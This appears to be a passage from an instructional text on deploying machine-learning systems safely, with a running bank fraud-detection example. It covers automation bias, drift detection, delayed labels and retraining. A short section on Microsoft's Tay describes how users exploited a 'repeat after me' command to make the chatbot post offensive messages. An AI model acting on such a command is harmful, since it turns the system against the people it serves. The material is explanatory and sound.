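The participants in Bean's study were imagining their symptoms, without the fear or urgency of a real illness. They took part in 2024, and newer models have replaced all three that they used. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) and *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested somewhat newer Google models with people who had real symptoms or upcoming appointments. The two studies measured the quality of the models' output and how prepared people felt, but did not compare users' decisions with the model's own answers, so they do not show whether the gap has narrowed.

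### Requests that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want a little at a time. An analyst might ask a language model to search for suspicious payments, then limit the search to new accounts, and later to last month's payments. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects the answers. They took 600 complete instructions for six tasks, including writing code and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into short pieces. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. They tested 15 models, running every instruction ten times in each format, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

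On average, the models' scores fell by 39 per cent when the instructions came in pieces over several turns. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o's average score fell from 93.0 to 59.1. It scored 90.9 when it received all the pieces as a list in one message, so most of the drop came from spreading the information over several turns rather than from splitting it up.

Laban and Hayashi found that models often attempted a complete answer too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on their own mistaken answer when more information arrived. The models' best runs were only 16 per cent worse than with complete instructions, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. An analyst who gets one good answer this way has therefore learned little about how the next attempt will go.

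GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1 to 76.6 when a final message repeated everything the user had said, but this was still well below its score on complete instructions. The researchers therefore advise users to put all their requirements in one message and send it in a new conversation. A bank could build this into its software by having analysts fill in a form, then sending the whole request at once.

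The researchers argue that real conversations are probably worse, because their simulated users always eventually supplied everything the model needed. That is plausible, but Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients poorly predicted how real people did. Newer models have since replaced the strongest ones in the experiment, such as GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the 39 per cent is not an estimate for current systems. The experiment cost about $5,000, and the bank could repeat a small part of it on whichever model it plans to use.

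### Professionals given wrong advice

Professionals know more about the task than Bean's participants did, but they can still accept bad advice. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a randomised trial of automation bias among doctors. NEJM Clinician reports that 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI assessed six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT, running GPT-4o. The researchers gave one group suggestions without errors and inserted serious mistakes into the other group's. About 70 per cent of each group consulted the suggestions, and despite their training, the physicians exposed to the flawed ones did significantly worse.

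An earlier experiment with 27 radiologists shows how large the effect can be. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how they read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct readings with a correct suggestion | Correct readings with a wrong suggestion |
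|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The experimenters invented the suggestions, so a real product might be wrong less often or in ways that are easier to spot.

Professionals do not always defer to a machine. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations, even though they reported trusting them less. The same paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied mainly on their own judgement. The bank therefore can't use a survey, or the behaviour of another profession, to infer how its analysts will behave.

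Changing what the screen shows may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one such change with a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, which its developer has also since superseded. They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases, three of which came with seriously flawed recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, averaged from three language models and shown as a number and a traffic light.

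The group with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit could be slight or substantial. The trial can't separate the effect of the accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The light might also be green beside a wrong answer if all three rating models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

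The bank could first tell analysts that only about one in seven blocked payments is fraudulent. Listing the reasons for each block is less certain to help. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increase people's trust in incorrect recommendations.

### Input checks

The wrong-unit error is easiest to stop before the model scores the payment. The bank's operating domain starts at €1, so a range check would reject every affected purchase under €100, such as a €60 cable that arrives as 60 cents. The check needs no fraud labels and could expose the fault within minutes.

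But a range check would miss a €450 phone recorded as €4.50, because €4.50 is a valid amount. If the merchants sold only expensive goods, every payment might pass the check. A comparison with recent history would catch this, because the group's median payment would be a hundredth of its usual size. A sale might halve the median, so the bank could set the alarm at a tenfold change and accept that it will miss smaller faults. The bank could also compare the amount sent to the model with the amount the customer actually pays, which would catch the error on a single purchase.

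The software should flag suspicious amounts, ask the merchants to resend the data, and keep the original values so that engineers can trace the fault. This is safer than automatically multiplying the amounts by 100, because some customers really do spend €4.50, and the correction would turn their payments into €450 purchases.

### Clarifying questions

An input check can detect that information is missing, but the system may have to ask the user for it. Doctors have long relied on asking patients for information. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the accepted diagnosis in 66 cases.

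Breda and colleagues tested the same idea on 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app, randomly assigning each to one of five versions of a Google chatbot. One version only answered the user's questions, while the other four asked about symptoms. For participants who reported a diagnosis from a healthcare provider, the chatbot counted as right if its top five suggestions included that diagnosis. The two versions that used standard medical questions were right in 77.5 per cent of cases, and the two that chose their own questions in 72.1 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. All four did better than the version that left the conversation to the user.

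Laban and Hayashi found that extra turns made answers worse, but they compared the same information supplied at once or in pieces. The medical questions brought out information that people would otherwise have omitted, so the findings are compatible. A sensible design asks the questions first, then puts all the answers into a single request to the model.

For disputed payments, the bank could ask when the customer last had the card and whether they recognise the merchant. It should ask only questions whose answers could change the decision, because people may give up on a long exchange. In the study by Tan and colleagues, about four in ten conversations ended before covering the person's chosen goals, whether the person used a structured assistant or an ordinary chatbot.

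### Abstention

If neither checks nor questions produce a usable input, the system can abstain, returning no answer and passing the case to someone else. The fraud model could return no score for payments affected by the wrong-unit error, and a simple spending limit could apply until the merchants corrected their software.

Analysts have to handle the payments on which the model abstains. If it abstained on just 0.5 per cent of daily payments and each took three minutes to handle, they would have 25 more hours of work a day, and tired analysts might start to approve everything.

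Abstention can also make a model look better than it is. Suppose the model caught 80 per cent of the 200 daily frauds when it scored every payment. It now declines to score some payments, including 20 of the frauds, and catches 153 of the other 180, or 85 per cent. If analysts catch only ten of the 20 it didn't score, the bank stops 163 frauds in total, or 81.5 per cent. The bank should report that combined figure, along with how often the model abstains.

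### Confirmation and undo

Some mistakes will get through, so the bank should make actions with serious consequences harder to take and easier to reverse. For instance, an analyst who wants to close an account over one blocked payment is probably about to shut out an honest customer.

A confirmation step works better if it is rare and specific. An "Are you sure?" box is unlikely to help, because an analyst who sees it hundreds of times a day will click without reading. A more specific step could show the analyst that the customer receives a salary into the account and has had only one blocked payment, then have the analyst enter the evidence of fraud. For large decisions, the bank could require a second analyst to decide without seeing the first analyst's decision.

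An undo option lets the analyst correct mistakes they didn't recognise at the time. The bank could suspend outgoing payments for 48 hours and contact the customer, rather than close the account immediately. The suspension would still inconvenience an honest customer, but they could keep the account. A thief might also try to reverse the suspension, so the bank would need to check the identity of anyone who asks to lift it.

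An undo button cannot recover money that has left the bank and gone to a criminal. The bank has to protect the customer before the money leaves, for example by delaying large transfers to a new recipient.

### Safe defaults

A default is the setting that applies when nobody chooses one. If an engineer leaves the fraud threshold blank and the software passes every payment by default, the bank misses all 200 daily frauds, worth €24,000. If the software blocks every payment instead, 99,800 legitimate payments fail. The software should reject the incomplete configuration and keep using the last threshold the bank tested and approved.

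Other defaults can limit the damage from a forgotten step. A new test system should have no connection to live accounts, and a new analyst should be able to suspend an account but not close it. People with a good reason can ask for more access, but if approval takes weeks, staff may start sharing passwords instead. The bank should therefore check how often people need an exception and change the default if nearly everyone does.

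A default can also encourage over-reliance. If the review screen opens with "fraud" already selected, a hurried analyst can accept it with one click. If neither option is preselected, the analyst has to choose one, which takes a second longer.

### Trials with real users

All these measures depend on how people behave, so the bank has to test them with analysts as well as with data. Bean and colleagues repeated their medical study with a language model in place of each human participant. The simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7 per cent of cases, far more often than the real ones. Their scores on each scenario were also unrelated to how well real people identified conditions in it, so the simulations were no guide to which scenarios people would find hard.

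The format of a test can affect the result as much as who takes it. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) re-examined a finding that ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of 51.6 per cent of emergencies. It reports that changing the required answer format could move a model's score on a single case from 0 to 100 per cent. The bank's trial should therefore use the screen and time limits that analysts will have at work.

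The bank can easily adapt Bean's design by comparing the model alone, analysts alone, and analysts with the model. It would need about 900 independent decisions in each of the two analyst groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 80 to 85 per cent correct decisions. Eighteen analysts in each group, each reviewing 50 payments, could make that many decisions, but decisions by the same person tend to be similar, so the bank should plan for more.

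The review of thyroid diagnosis recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision. Suppose the bank does this for 200 payments, and analysts correct 24 of their own mistakes after seeing the model's output but abandon 15 correct decisions. The net gain of nine correct decisions would look like a modest success in a summary, but the 15 reversals are more useful to the designers because they show which outputs mislead people. Some of the test cases should contain planted errors, including a payment in the wrong unit, because otherwise the trial may end before anyone has seen how analysts respond to such an error.

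Asking analysts whether they like the tool is not enough. Tan and colleagues randomly assigned 802 adults to use a structured assistant or an ordinary chatbot before a medical appointment. Among those who answered a survey afterwards, 73.8 per cent of the assistant's users felt prepared, compared with 57.0 per cent of the chatbot's. Clinicians also rated the assistant's conversations as more comprehensive. But the clinicians' and participants' ratings were not significantly correlated, so a participant's satisfaction was a poor indicator of the conversation's quality.

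## Detecting and correcting drift when conditions change

A trial with analysts, like a test on past payments, shows only how well the system worked at the time. When conditions change, the bank has to notice which changes matter, work out what kind they are, and choose a response that fits, because the wrong one can make things worse.

### Three kinds of drift

As before, X stands for a payment's features and Y for the correct answer. One can split their joint distribution P(X, Y), which describes how often each combination occurs, in two ways:

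P(X, Y) = P(Y | X) · P(X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y)

P(Y | X) is the chance that a payment with given features is fraudulent. P(X | Y) describes what frauds, or legitimate payments, typically look like. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that predict students' answers, uses this split to define three kinds of drift:

- Covariate shift is a change in P(X) while P(Y | X) stays the same.
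- Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same.
- Concept drift is a change in P(Y | X) while P(X) stays the same.

As an example of covariate shift, suppose the bank wrongly blocks 0.2 per cent of legitimate payments under €20, 1 per cent of those between €20 and €100, and 3 per cent of larger ones. If these bands make up 50, 30 and 20 per cent of legitimate payments, the overall rate is 1 per cent. If customers then start making larger purchases and the shares become 40, 30 and 30 per cent, the overall rate rises to 1.28 per cent, which adds about 280 wrongly blocked payments a day, although no kind of payment has become more or less likely to be fraudulent.

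Label shift would occur if a gang got hold of more stolen cards and committed the same kinds of fraud twice as often. The model would still catch 80 per cent of frauds, but with 400 a day instead of 200, it would miss 80 instead of 40. About one in four blocked payments would be fraudulent, instead of one in seven.

In concept drift, the fraudsters change tactics. Suppose honest customers with old accounts make 200 daytime electronics purchases a day, and the model passes them all because such purchases have almost never been fraudulent. Gangs then learn to take over old accounts, and switch 40 of the frauds that the model used to catch each day to purchases of this kind. The chance that such a purchase is fraudulent rises from nearly zero to one in six. The model again misses 80 frauds a day, but this time out of 200, so its catch rate falls to 60 per cent.

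The last two examples are easy to confuse, partly because label shift, like concept drift, changes P(Y | X), as a table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows. If fraud doubles, any given payment is more likely to be fraudulent. But label shift multiplies the odds of fraud by the same factor for every payment, whereas concept drift can change the odds for only one kind of payment. A single correction can therefore fix the scores after label shift but not after concept drift.

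Terminology also varies. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a widely read review, applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution, and *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) uses "pure covariate drift" for what most others call covariate shift. Real changes often combine more than one kind of drift. For example, American hospitals' move to a new edition of the diagnostic codes affected both the inputs to their models and the definitions of some outcomes.

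### Comparing recent inputs with older ones

The quickest check compares incoming payments with those the model was trained on. It needs no labels, so the bank can run it every day.

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two sets of data would be if both came from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test does this for a single numeric variable, such as payment amount. For every amount, it compares the share of payments at or below that amount in each sample, and takes the largest gap. In the covariate shift example, the gap is at least 10 percentage points, because payments under €20 fell from 50 to 40 per cent of the total.

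With 100,000 payments in each sample, any gap above about 0.6 percentage points is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level, and a public holiday could easily cause a gap that large. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a study of supply-chain models in live use where every KS test was highly significant but none of the differences mattered in practice. The test checks only whether anything has changed, and in a large system something nearly always has.

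The population stability index (PSI), which comes from credit scoring, measures the size of the change instead. The engineers divide a feature into bins and calculate

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) · ln(new share / old share)

where Σ means adding up the results for all the bins and ln is the natural logarithm. For the change in amounts:

| Amount | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
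| Under €20 | 50% | 40% | 0.022 |
| €20 to €100 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Over €100 | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.063 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The shift in the example would not trigger an alert, even though the bank now wrongly blocks 28 per cent more payments. Conversely, a shift with a PSI of 0.3 might have no effect if the model barely uses that feature.

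These levels also do not depend on the amount of data. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) notes that the PSI expected from chance alone depends on the sample size and the number of bins. If the bank compared two samples of 100 payments from an unchanged population, the PSI would exceed 0.1 about 8 per cent of the time with three bins and roughly 80 per cent of the time with ten. The PSI is infinite if a bin is empty in only one sample, as happens when customers start using a new payment app.

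Neither method would detect the concept drift example. It adds 40 payments a day to one combination of features, out of 100,000 payments in total, so the distribution of each individual feature hardly changes.

### Watching errors as labels arrive

Once the bank knows which payments were fraudulent, it can monitor the error rate directly, but choosing how far back to look is difficult. Averaging over six months instead of a week reduces random variation but takes longer to show a real change.

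ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses the period itself. Suppose the bank gives it a 1 for every fraud the model missed and a 0 for every fraud it caught. *Data stream mining for predicting software build outcomes using source code metrics* (2016) describes the basic procedure:

1. Add the newest result to the window, which holds all the results since the last detected change.
2. Split the window into an older and a newer part at every possible point, and compare the averages of the two parts.
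3. If the difference at any split is larger than a set limit, conclude that the error rate has changed and discard the older part.
4. Otherwise keep the whole window and wait for the next result.

The limit has to allow for chance, which affects small samples more. In a version analysed in *Finite-time Analysis of Globally Nonstationary Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021), it follows from a margin around each average:

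√(ln(T³) / 2n₁) + √(ln(T³) / 2n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of results in the two parts, and T is the number in the whole run. The chance that any one average falls outside its margin is at most 2/T³. There are fewer than T² possible parts to check, so the chance of any false alarm in the whole run is at most 2/T.

Suppose T is 10,000 and the window holds 6,000 results, or 30 days of frauds, with a miss rate of 20 per cent. The gangs then change tactics and the rate jumps to 40 per cent. After one day there are 200 new results and the limit is 31 percentage points, so the 20-point difference causes no alarm. The limit falls to 23 points after two days and just under 20 after three, so ADWIN will probably detect the change that day or soon after. It then discards the 6,000 older results, so the average reflects the new miss rate.

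An engineer who compared each day's count with the usual one would have detected the change sooner than ADWIN. The bank normally misses about 40 frauds a day, give or take five or six, so 80 would stand out on the first day. ADWIN is slower because it checks every split with almost no false alarms, and it is more useful when errors rise gradually and nobody knows which periods to compare. Its guarantee on false alarms assumes that results are independent, but fraud tends to come in bursts from the same gang, so the true rate of false alarms will be higher.

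### When labels come late

The calculation above counts days from when the labels arrive. If the bank learns about missed frauds only through chargebacks (the formal reversals of disputed payments), and these take 45 days, then 40 × 45 = 1,800 extra frauds pass before the first evidence arrives. At €120 each, they cost €216,000. ADWIN would then need about three more days of labels.

The bank could not have detected the problem sooner from the inputs. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) explains that until the labels are known, a change in P(Y | X) is detectable only if P(X) changes as well. Blocked payments in the example do fall, from 1,158 to 1,118 a day, because the model catches 40 fewer frauds. The drop would be visible over a month, but a slight change in honest customers' habits could easily cause or hide it.

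Some tools estimate a model's performance without labels, from its own scores. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes the best-known open-source method, NannyML's confidence-based performance estimation. If the model gives 100 payments a 1 per cent chance of fraud each and passes them all, it should miss about one fraud. The bank can add up the scores of all the payments the model passes to get the expected number of missed frauds, which is 40 a day. After the fraudsters change tactics, the new frauds get the same near-zero scores as the honest electronics purchases, so the estimate stays at 40 while the true figure is 80. The method works well as long as the scores are accurate probabilities, but concept drift makes them inaccurate.

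But the bank does not have to wait for the slowest labels. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) measured a live fraud system in which only 1 per cent of compromised cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, but 30 per cent were blocked within a day and most within a week to ten days. If the frauds the model misses were reported as quickly, the number reported within a day of the fraud would rise from 12 to 24 daily. A week of such reports would leave little doubt that missed fraud had increased. The bank should compare only frauds reported within the same time after payment, because some of last week's frauds will not have been reported yet, which makes them seem fewer than last year's.

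Estimates from early labels can also be biased. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that this happens when the delay in receiving a label depends on the model or on the answer; otherwise, the estimate is merely out of date. Customers who check their accounts every day report fraud sooner than those who don't, so a scheme aimed at people who rarely check would be undercounted in the early figures.

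A random audit avoids this bias but finds rare events slowly. After the change of tactics, about one passed payment in 1,200 is fraudulent. If analysts checked 100 of these payments at random each day, they would find one fraud about every 12 days, far too slowly to show that the rate had doubled. Random audits are more practical where errors are common, and more valuable where labels take longer to arrive than in banking. Insurers, for example, may wait years to learn the final cost of a claim.

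### The sepsis alert that a hospital switched off

In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off a model that warned staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software company Epic Systems had built the model, and many American hospitals used it. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, attribute the decision to spurious alerts during the Covid-19 pandemic. They say the pandemic had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would make this a case of concept drift. One of them chaired the hospital committee that made the decision.

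Later measurements confirm the sharp rise in alerts but leave its cause less certain. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first Covid-19 case with the third week after it. The number of hospital patients fell by 35 per cent, from 10,159 to 6,634, while the number of alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, so the share of patients with an alert rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

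Part of this rise came from a change in the mix of patients, since the hospitals had cancelled planned operations and healthier patients were missing from the wards. But even if none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, the share would have risen only to about 14 per cent. The remaining 410 daily alerts came from new patients or from changes in the condition of existing ones. Some of these alerts may have been correct, since many Covid-19 patients were gravely ill. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their figures whether the link between symptoms and sepsis had changed or the hospitals just had more patients with symptoms that trigger the model's alerts.

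The hospital could act before settling that question. Nurses complained of too many alerts, and the hospital paused them within three to four weeks of its first Covid-19 admission. Staff noticed the problem because the alerts interrupted their work, whereas missed cases of sepsis would have given them no signal.

### How quickly models age

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, made an early attempt to measure drift across different fields. They applied four common types of model to each of 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices. They trained each model on one year of data, tested it at randomly chosen later dates, and divided its later error by its error at the start. Performance got worse over time in 91 per cent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset.

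The figure measures how common ageing was, but not how severe. The datasets also came from only four sources of activity, and 11 of them were share prices. The differences between models are more useful. On the same weather data, a neural network was accurate for a year and then failed abruptly, while a simple linear model stayed accurate throughout. In other cases, the average error hardly changed but individual errors varied much more.

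The results of Vela and colleagues support the claim that the size of a visible change in the data is a poor guide to how much a particular model's performance will decline. They go too far in concluding that model ageing is a separate phenomenon from drift in the data. A fixed model's expected error depends only on the joint distribution of inputs and answers, so if that distribution stays the same, the measured error can rise only by chance.

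Recent studies have found that models lose accuracy over time at very different rates. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) shows a widening gap between a model trained once, in January 2012, and one updated every month. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained image models to tell male from female portraits in American school yearbooks from 1905 to 2013, then tested them on later years. One of the most accurate networks scored 92.8 per cent on portraits from its training period but 13.9 points lower on later ones, while the simplest lost 7.1 points. Most models lost about three points when sorting scientific papers by subject.

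Holzinger and Colletti take this as a warning against choosing the model with the best score at training time. But the accurate network still scored about 79 per cent on later portraits, against about 62 for the simple one, and its lead disappeared only on the most distant years. The bank should therefore compare the candidates' scores on later months, over the whole period it expects to use the model, and pay less attention to how many points each one loses.

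Medical records give a more realistic picture of slow decline. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (Xiong, Guo and colleagues, 2026) studied models that predict suicide attempts from the records of a Boston hospital group. It compared older models with new ones by how far their AUC exceeded 0.5, the score of a random guess. A model trained on all the available years lost 5.14 per cent of this margin after two years and 12.1 per cent after eight. A 12.1 per cent loss would lower an AUC of 0.85 to about 0.81. Models trained on a single year lost more than 17 per cent over eight years.

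The team's own method lost 7.65 per cent. It treats the future as a mixture of patterns from past years, discards mixtures that fit current patients badly, and chooses the model with the best worst-case result across the remaining mixtures. The researchers acknowledge that this would not prepare a model for an event unlike any in the past, such as a new pandemic.

A decline of this size can still matter to patients. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* estimates the effect of using a sepsis model trained on admissions from 2008 to 2010 to assess patients from 2017 to 2019. Among 100 intensive-care patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the other 89, a change that a single ward would probably not notice.

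### How false alarms wear monitoring down

If the bank tested 40 features every day at the 5 per cent level, it would average two false alarms a day, or 730 a year, even if nothing changed. If two harmful changes occur in that year, the engineers will have dismissed hundreds of alarms before the first one that matters, and may well dismiss that one too.

A stricter level of 0.1 per cent would reduce the false alarms to about 15 a year, but a test on 100,000 payments would still keep flagging differences that are real but unimportant. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, by Tan, Shih and colleagues at American Express (2025), describes controlling false positives as extremely challenging when datasets are very large and labels arrive late. The paper adapts statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that raises an alarm when a monitored figure leaves its usual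 range.

A better remedy is to base alarms on the consequences of a change. The bank knows how often it wrongly blocks legitimate payments in each band, so when payment amounts shift, it can estimate the new overall rate of wrongful blocks. In the covariate shift example that rate is 1.28 per cent, below the limit of 1.5 per cent that the bank set before release. The bank should note this in the weekly report and raise an urgent alarm only if the rate approaches the limit. The estimate holds only while the rates within each band stay the same, so the bank should check it against real complaints.

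Shopping changes predictably between November and December, so the bank should compare each December's data with the previous December's. Vela and colleagues found yearly cycles in models' errors even where the data showed no obvious seasonal pattern. In their study, a neural network trained on three months of weather data had higher peaks of error than one trained on a full year.

The bank should also record what the engineers did about each alarm. If nobody has acted on an alarm in a year, probably its threshold is too low or it measures the wrong thing.

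### Choosing a response

Finlayson and colleagues match common causes of drift in hospitals to suitable remedies, and much of their advice applies elsewhere. The bank's options are:

| Response | When it fits | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the input | A software change has altered the data on its way to the model | The data is correct and the world has changed |
| Recalibrate the scores | Fraud has become more or less common | Frauds look different from before |
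| Retrain | The link between features and fraud has changed | Recent labels are missing or wrong |
| Restrict use | The failures affect a group the bank can identify | Staff cannot handle the excluded cases |
| Roll back | A new model version caused the problem | The old version suits current conditions even less |
| Switch off | The outputs do more harm than good | There is no adequate fallback |

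Identifying the cause should come first, because some apparent drift is only a change in record-keeping. *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by the same team, describes how a model that predicted deaths in intensive care suddenly performed worse when the hospital switched to record software that stored the same measurements differently. After the researchers adjusted the input, the model worked with both systems.

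#### Recalibrating

Recalibration adjusts the scores without changing how the model ranks payments. When fraud doubles, the odds that any payment is fraudulent also double. A payment that the model scores at 2.6 per cent now has about a 5 per cent chance of being fraudulent, which is the bank's threshold for blocking payments. The bank can double the odds in every score or lower its threshold to 2.6 per cent. Either change takes minutes and requires only a good estimate of how common fraud has become.

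The same step would do harm after the change of tactics. The electronics purchases have scores near zero, so a threshold of 2.6 per cent would still let them through and would block more honest customers elsewhere. Before recalibrating, the engineers should check whether the extra missed frauds resemble the old ones.

#### Retraining

Retraining can teach the model the new tactic, but only if the training data has correct labels. If labels take 45 days to arrive, the latest 45 days of payments contain 3,600 missed frauds that the bank's records still show as legitimate. Half of them are electronics purchases in the new pattern. A model trained on those records would learn that the pattern is safe. The bank should therefore leave out payments until customers have had time to dispute them, except those it has already confirmed as fraud or checked by hand.

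Too much old data causes the opposite problem. Suppose ten days of chargebacks have identified 400 frauds that fit the pattern. If the engineers add them to a year of payments, 400 frauds and 73,000 honest purchases fit the pattern, so the model estimates a 0.5 per cent chance of fraud and approves every such payment. Trained on those ten days alone, the model would estimate a one in six chance and block them. Yet Xiong and colleagues found that models trained on many years of data deteriorated less over time than those trained on one. Engineers can compromise by keeping the long history but giving recent payments more weight.

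*Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) describes another compromise. It combines the scores of two models, one trained on older payments with settled labels and one on recent alerts that investigators have checked. This combination adapts quickly to changes among suspicious payments, but it would be slow to learn the electronics pattern because those purchases raise no alerts.

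Retraining doesn't help when the model's features can't separate fraud from ordinary purchases. If the gangs hid their 40 frauds among 10,000 ordinary supermarket purchases, each purchase would have a 0.4 per cent chance of being fraudulent, and even a perfectly trained model would let the frauds through. The bank would need a new feature, such as whether the customer is using an unfamiliar phone.

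#### Restricting, rolling back and switching off

While it waits for labels, the bank can restrict the model's use. It could ask customers in the app to confirm electronics purchases from old accounts. This would affect only 240 payments a day and protect the bank whatever score the model gives them.

Rolling back to an earlier version of a model is quick, but it does nothing about a change in the outside world. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback* (2026) tested a system that could choose to retrain the model, send an alert, or roll back. On five data streams with known drift dates, the system retrained less often before the first planned change than a simpler rule with two options, but its overall result was as good or better on only one of the five. A wider choice of responses can reduce needless retraining but worsen the overall result if the system waits when it should act.

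A weakened model may still be worth running. After the change of tactics, the bank's model catches 120 frauds a day, worth €14,400, and wrongly blocks 998 legitimate payments. Switching it off would save money only if each wrongful block cost more than about €14. The hospital's position was different because nurses could still watch for sepsis themselves and, as Wong and colleagues note, nobody had shown that sepsis warning systems reliably improved patients' outcomes.

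#### Timing and checking the change

When drift is slow, there is no obvious moment to act. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for tracking changes in medical data, recommends scheduled retraining and recalibration, with trend-based thresholds that trigger maintenance before the model becomes unsafe. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) treats the timing as a trade-off between keeping performance steady and staying within a budget for interventions. For the bank, the 40 extra missed frauds cost €4,800 a day. If a €50,000 retraining project enables the model to catch all of them, it pays for itself in about 11 days, not counting the cost of any extra wrongful blocks.

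A retrained model can also be worse than the one it replaces, so it must meet the original thresholds again on payments made after its training data ends. *dashi* warns that a random split, which mixes old and recent records, can make a model look more robust than it is.

Large payment processors commonly run a new model alongside the old one before letting it make decisions. This can shorten the wait for labels. If the new version differs only in blocking the electronics pattern, the two models will disagree on about 240 payments a day, which analysts could check in 12 hours of work. They should find about 40 frauds and 200 honest purchases. Blocking the whole pattern would return the catch rate to 80 per cent and raise the rate of wrongful blocks to 1.2 per cent, still within the bank's limit.

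## Controlling systems that keep learning from use

A retrained model learns from data that an earlier model has shaped. The bank's first fraud model learned from payments made before any model blocked anything. Each later model learns mostly from payments that the previous one approved. The bank's data can therefore become misleading even if customers and criminals behave as before.

### Four ways of learning from use

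Systems learn from use in several ways, which differ in how easily someone can test a change before it affects anyone.

| Form of learning | What changes | Example at the bank | Chance to test first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online learning | The parameters, after every case or small batch | The fraud model adjusts itself as each dispute arrives | Little or none |
| Scheduled retraining | The parameters, on planned dates | Engineers train a new version every quarter | Good |
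| Reinforcement learning from user reactions | The parameters, towards whatever earns good reactions | A chatbot learns from customers' ratings | Good, if the developer updates in batches |
| Stored memories | Notes added to the model's input, while the parameters stay fixed | An assistant saves notes on past disputes and reads them later | Poor, because the notes keep changing |

AESIA's guide counts both scheduled retraining and automatic self-updating as continued learning. A quarterly update can contain the same errors as an hourly one, but engineers have more time to find them.

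### Tay

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016, and it began posting racist messages the same day. *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile* (Ingram, 2016) described Tay as an experiment in real-time machine learning. By 25 March Microsoft had taken Tay offline and apologised. Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft's research division, wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked one specific attack. According to a student newspaper, The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), users could tweet "repeat after me" at Tay, and it would post whatever followed.

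Tay is therefore weaker evidence about the dangers of learning than its reputation suggests. A bot with fixed parameters would also repeat insults if it had the same command. Tay may have learned some of its other messages from users, but Microsoft could have prevented the repeated ones by removing the command or filtering its output.

Microsoft's engineers then suppressed the racist and sexist remarks. But on 30 March, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, they accidentally released the bot again while testing it, and it posted messages about drugs. A test version with no access to the live account could not have posted them there.

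### When blocked payments have no labels

Retraining creates a feedback loop, because the bank's model decides which payments will ever get a label. It approves 98,842 payments a day and blocks 1,158. Customers eventually dispute the 40 frauds among the approved payments, but the blocked ones stay unlabelled. If the engineers retrain on approved payments alone, the fraud rate in their data is

40 / 98,842 ≈ 0.04 per cent

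instead of the true 0.2 per cent. Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Stream LLM-Guided Reward Design for Reject-Inference-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same problem at the online marketplace eBay. Models trained on approved payments see a narrower, less risky set than the one they have to judge.

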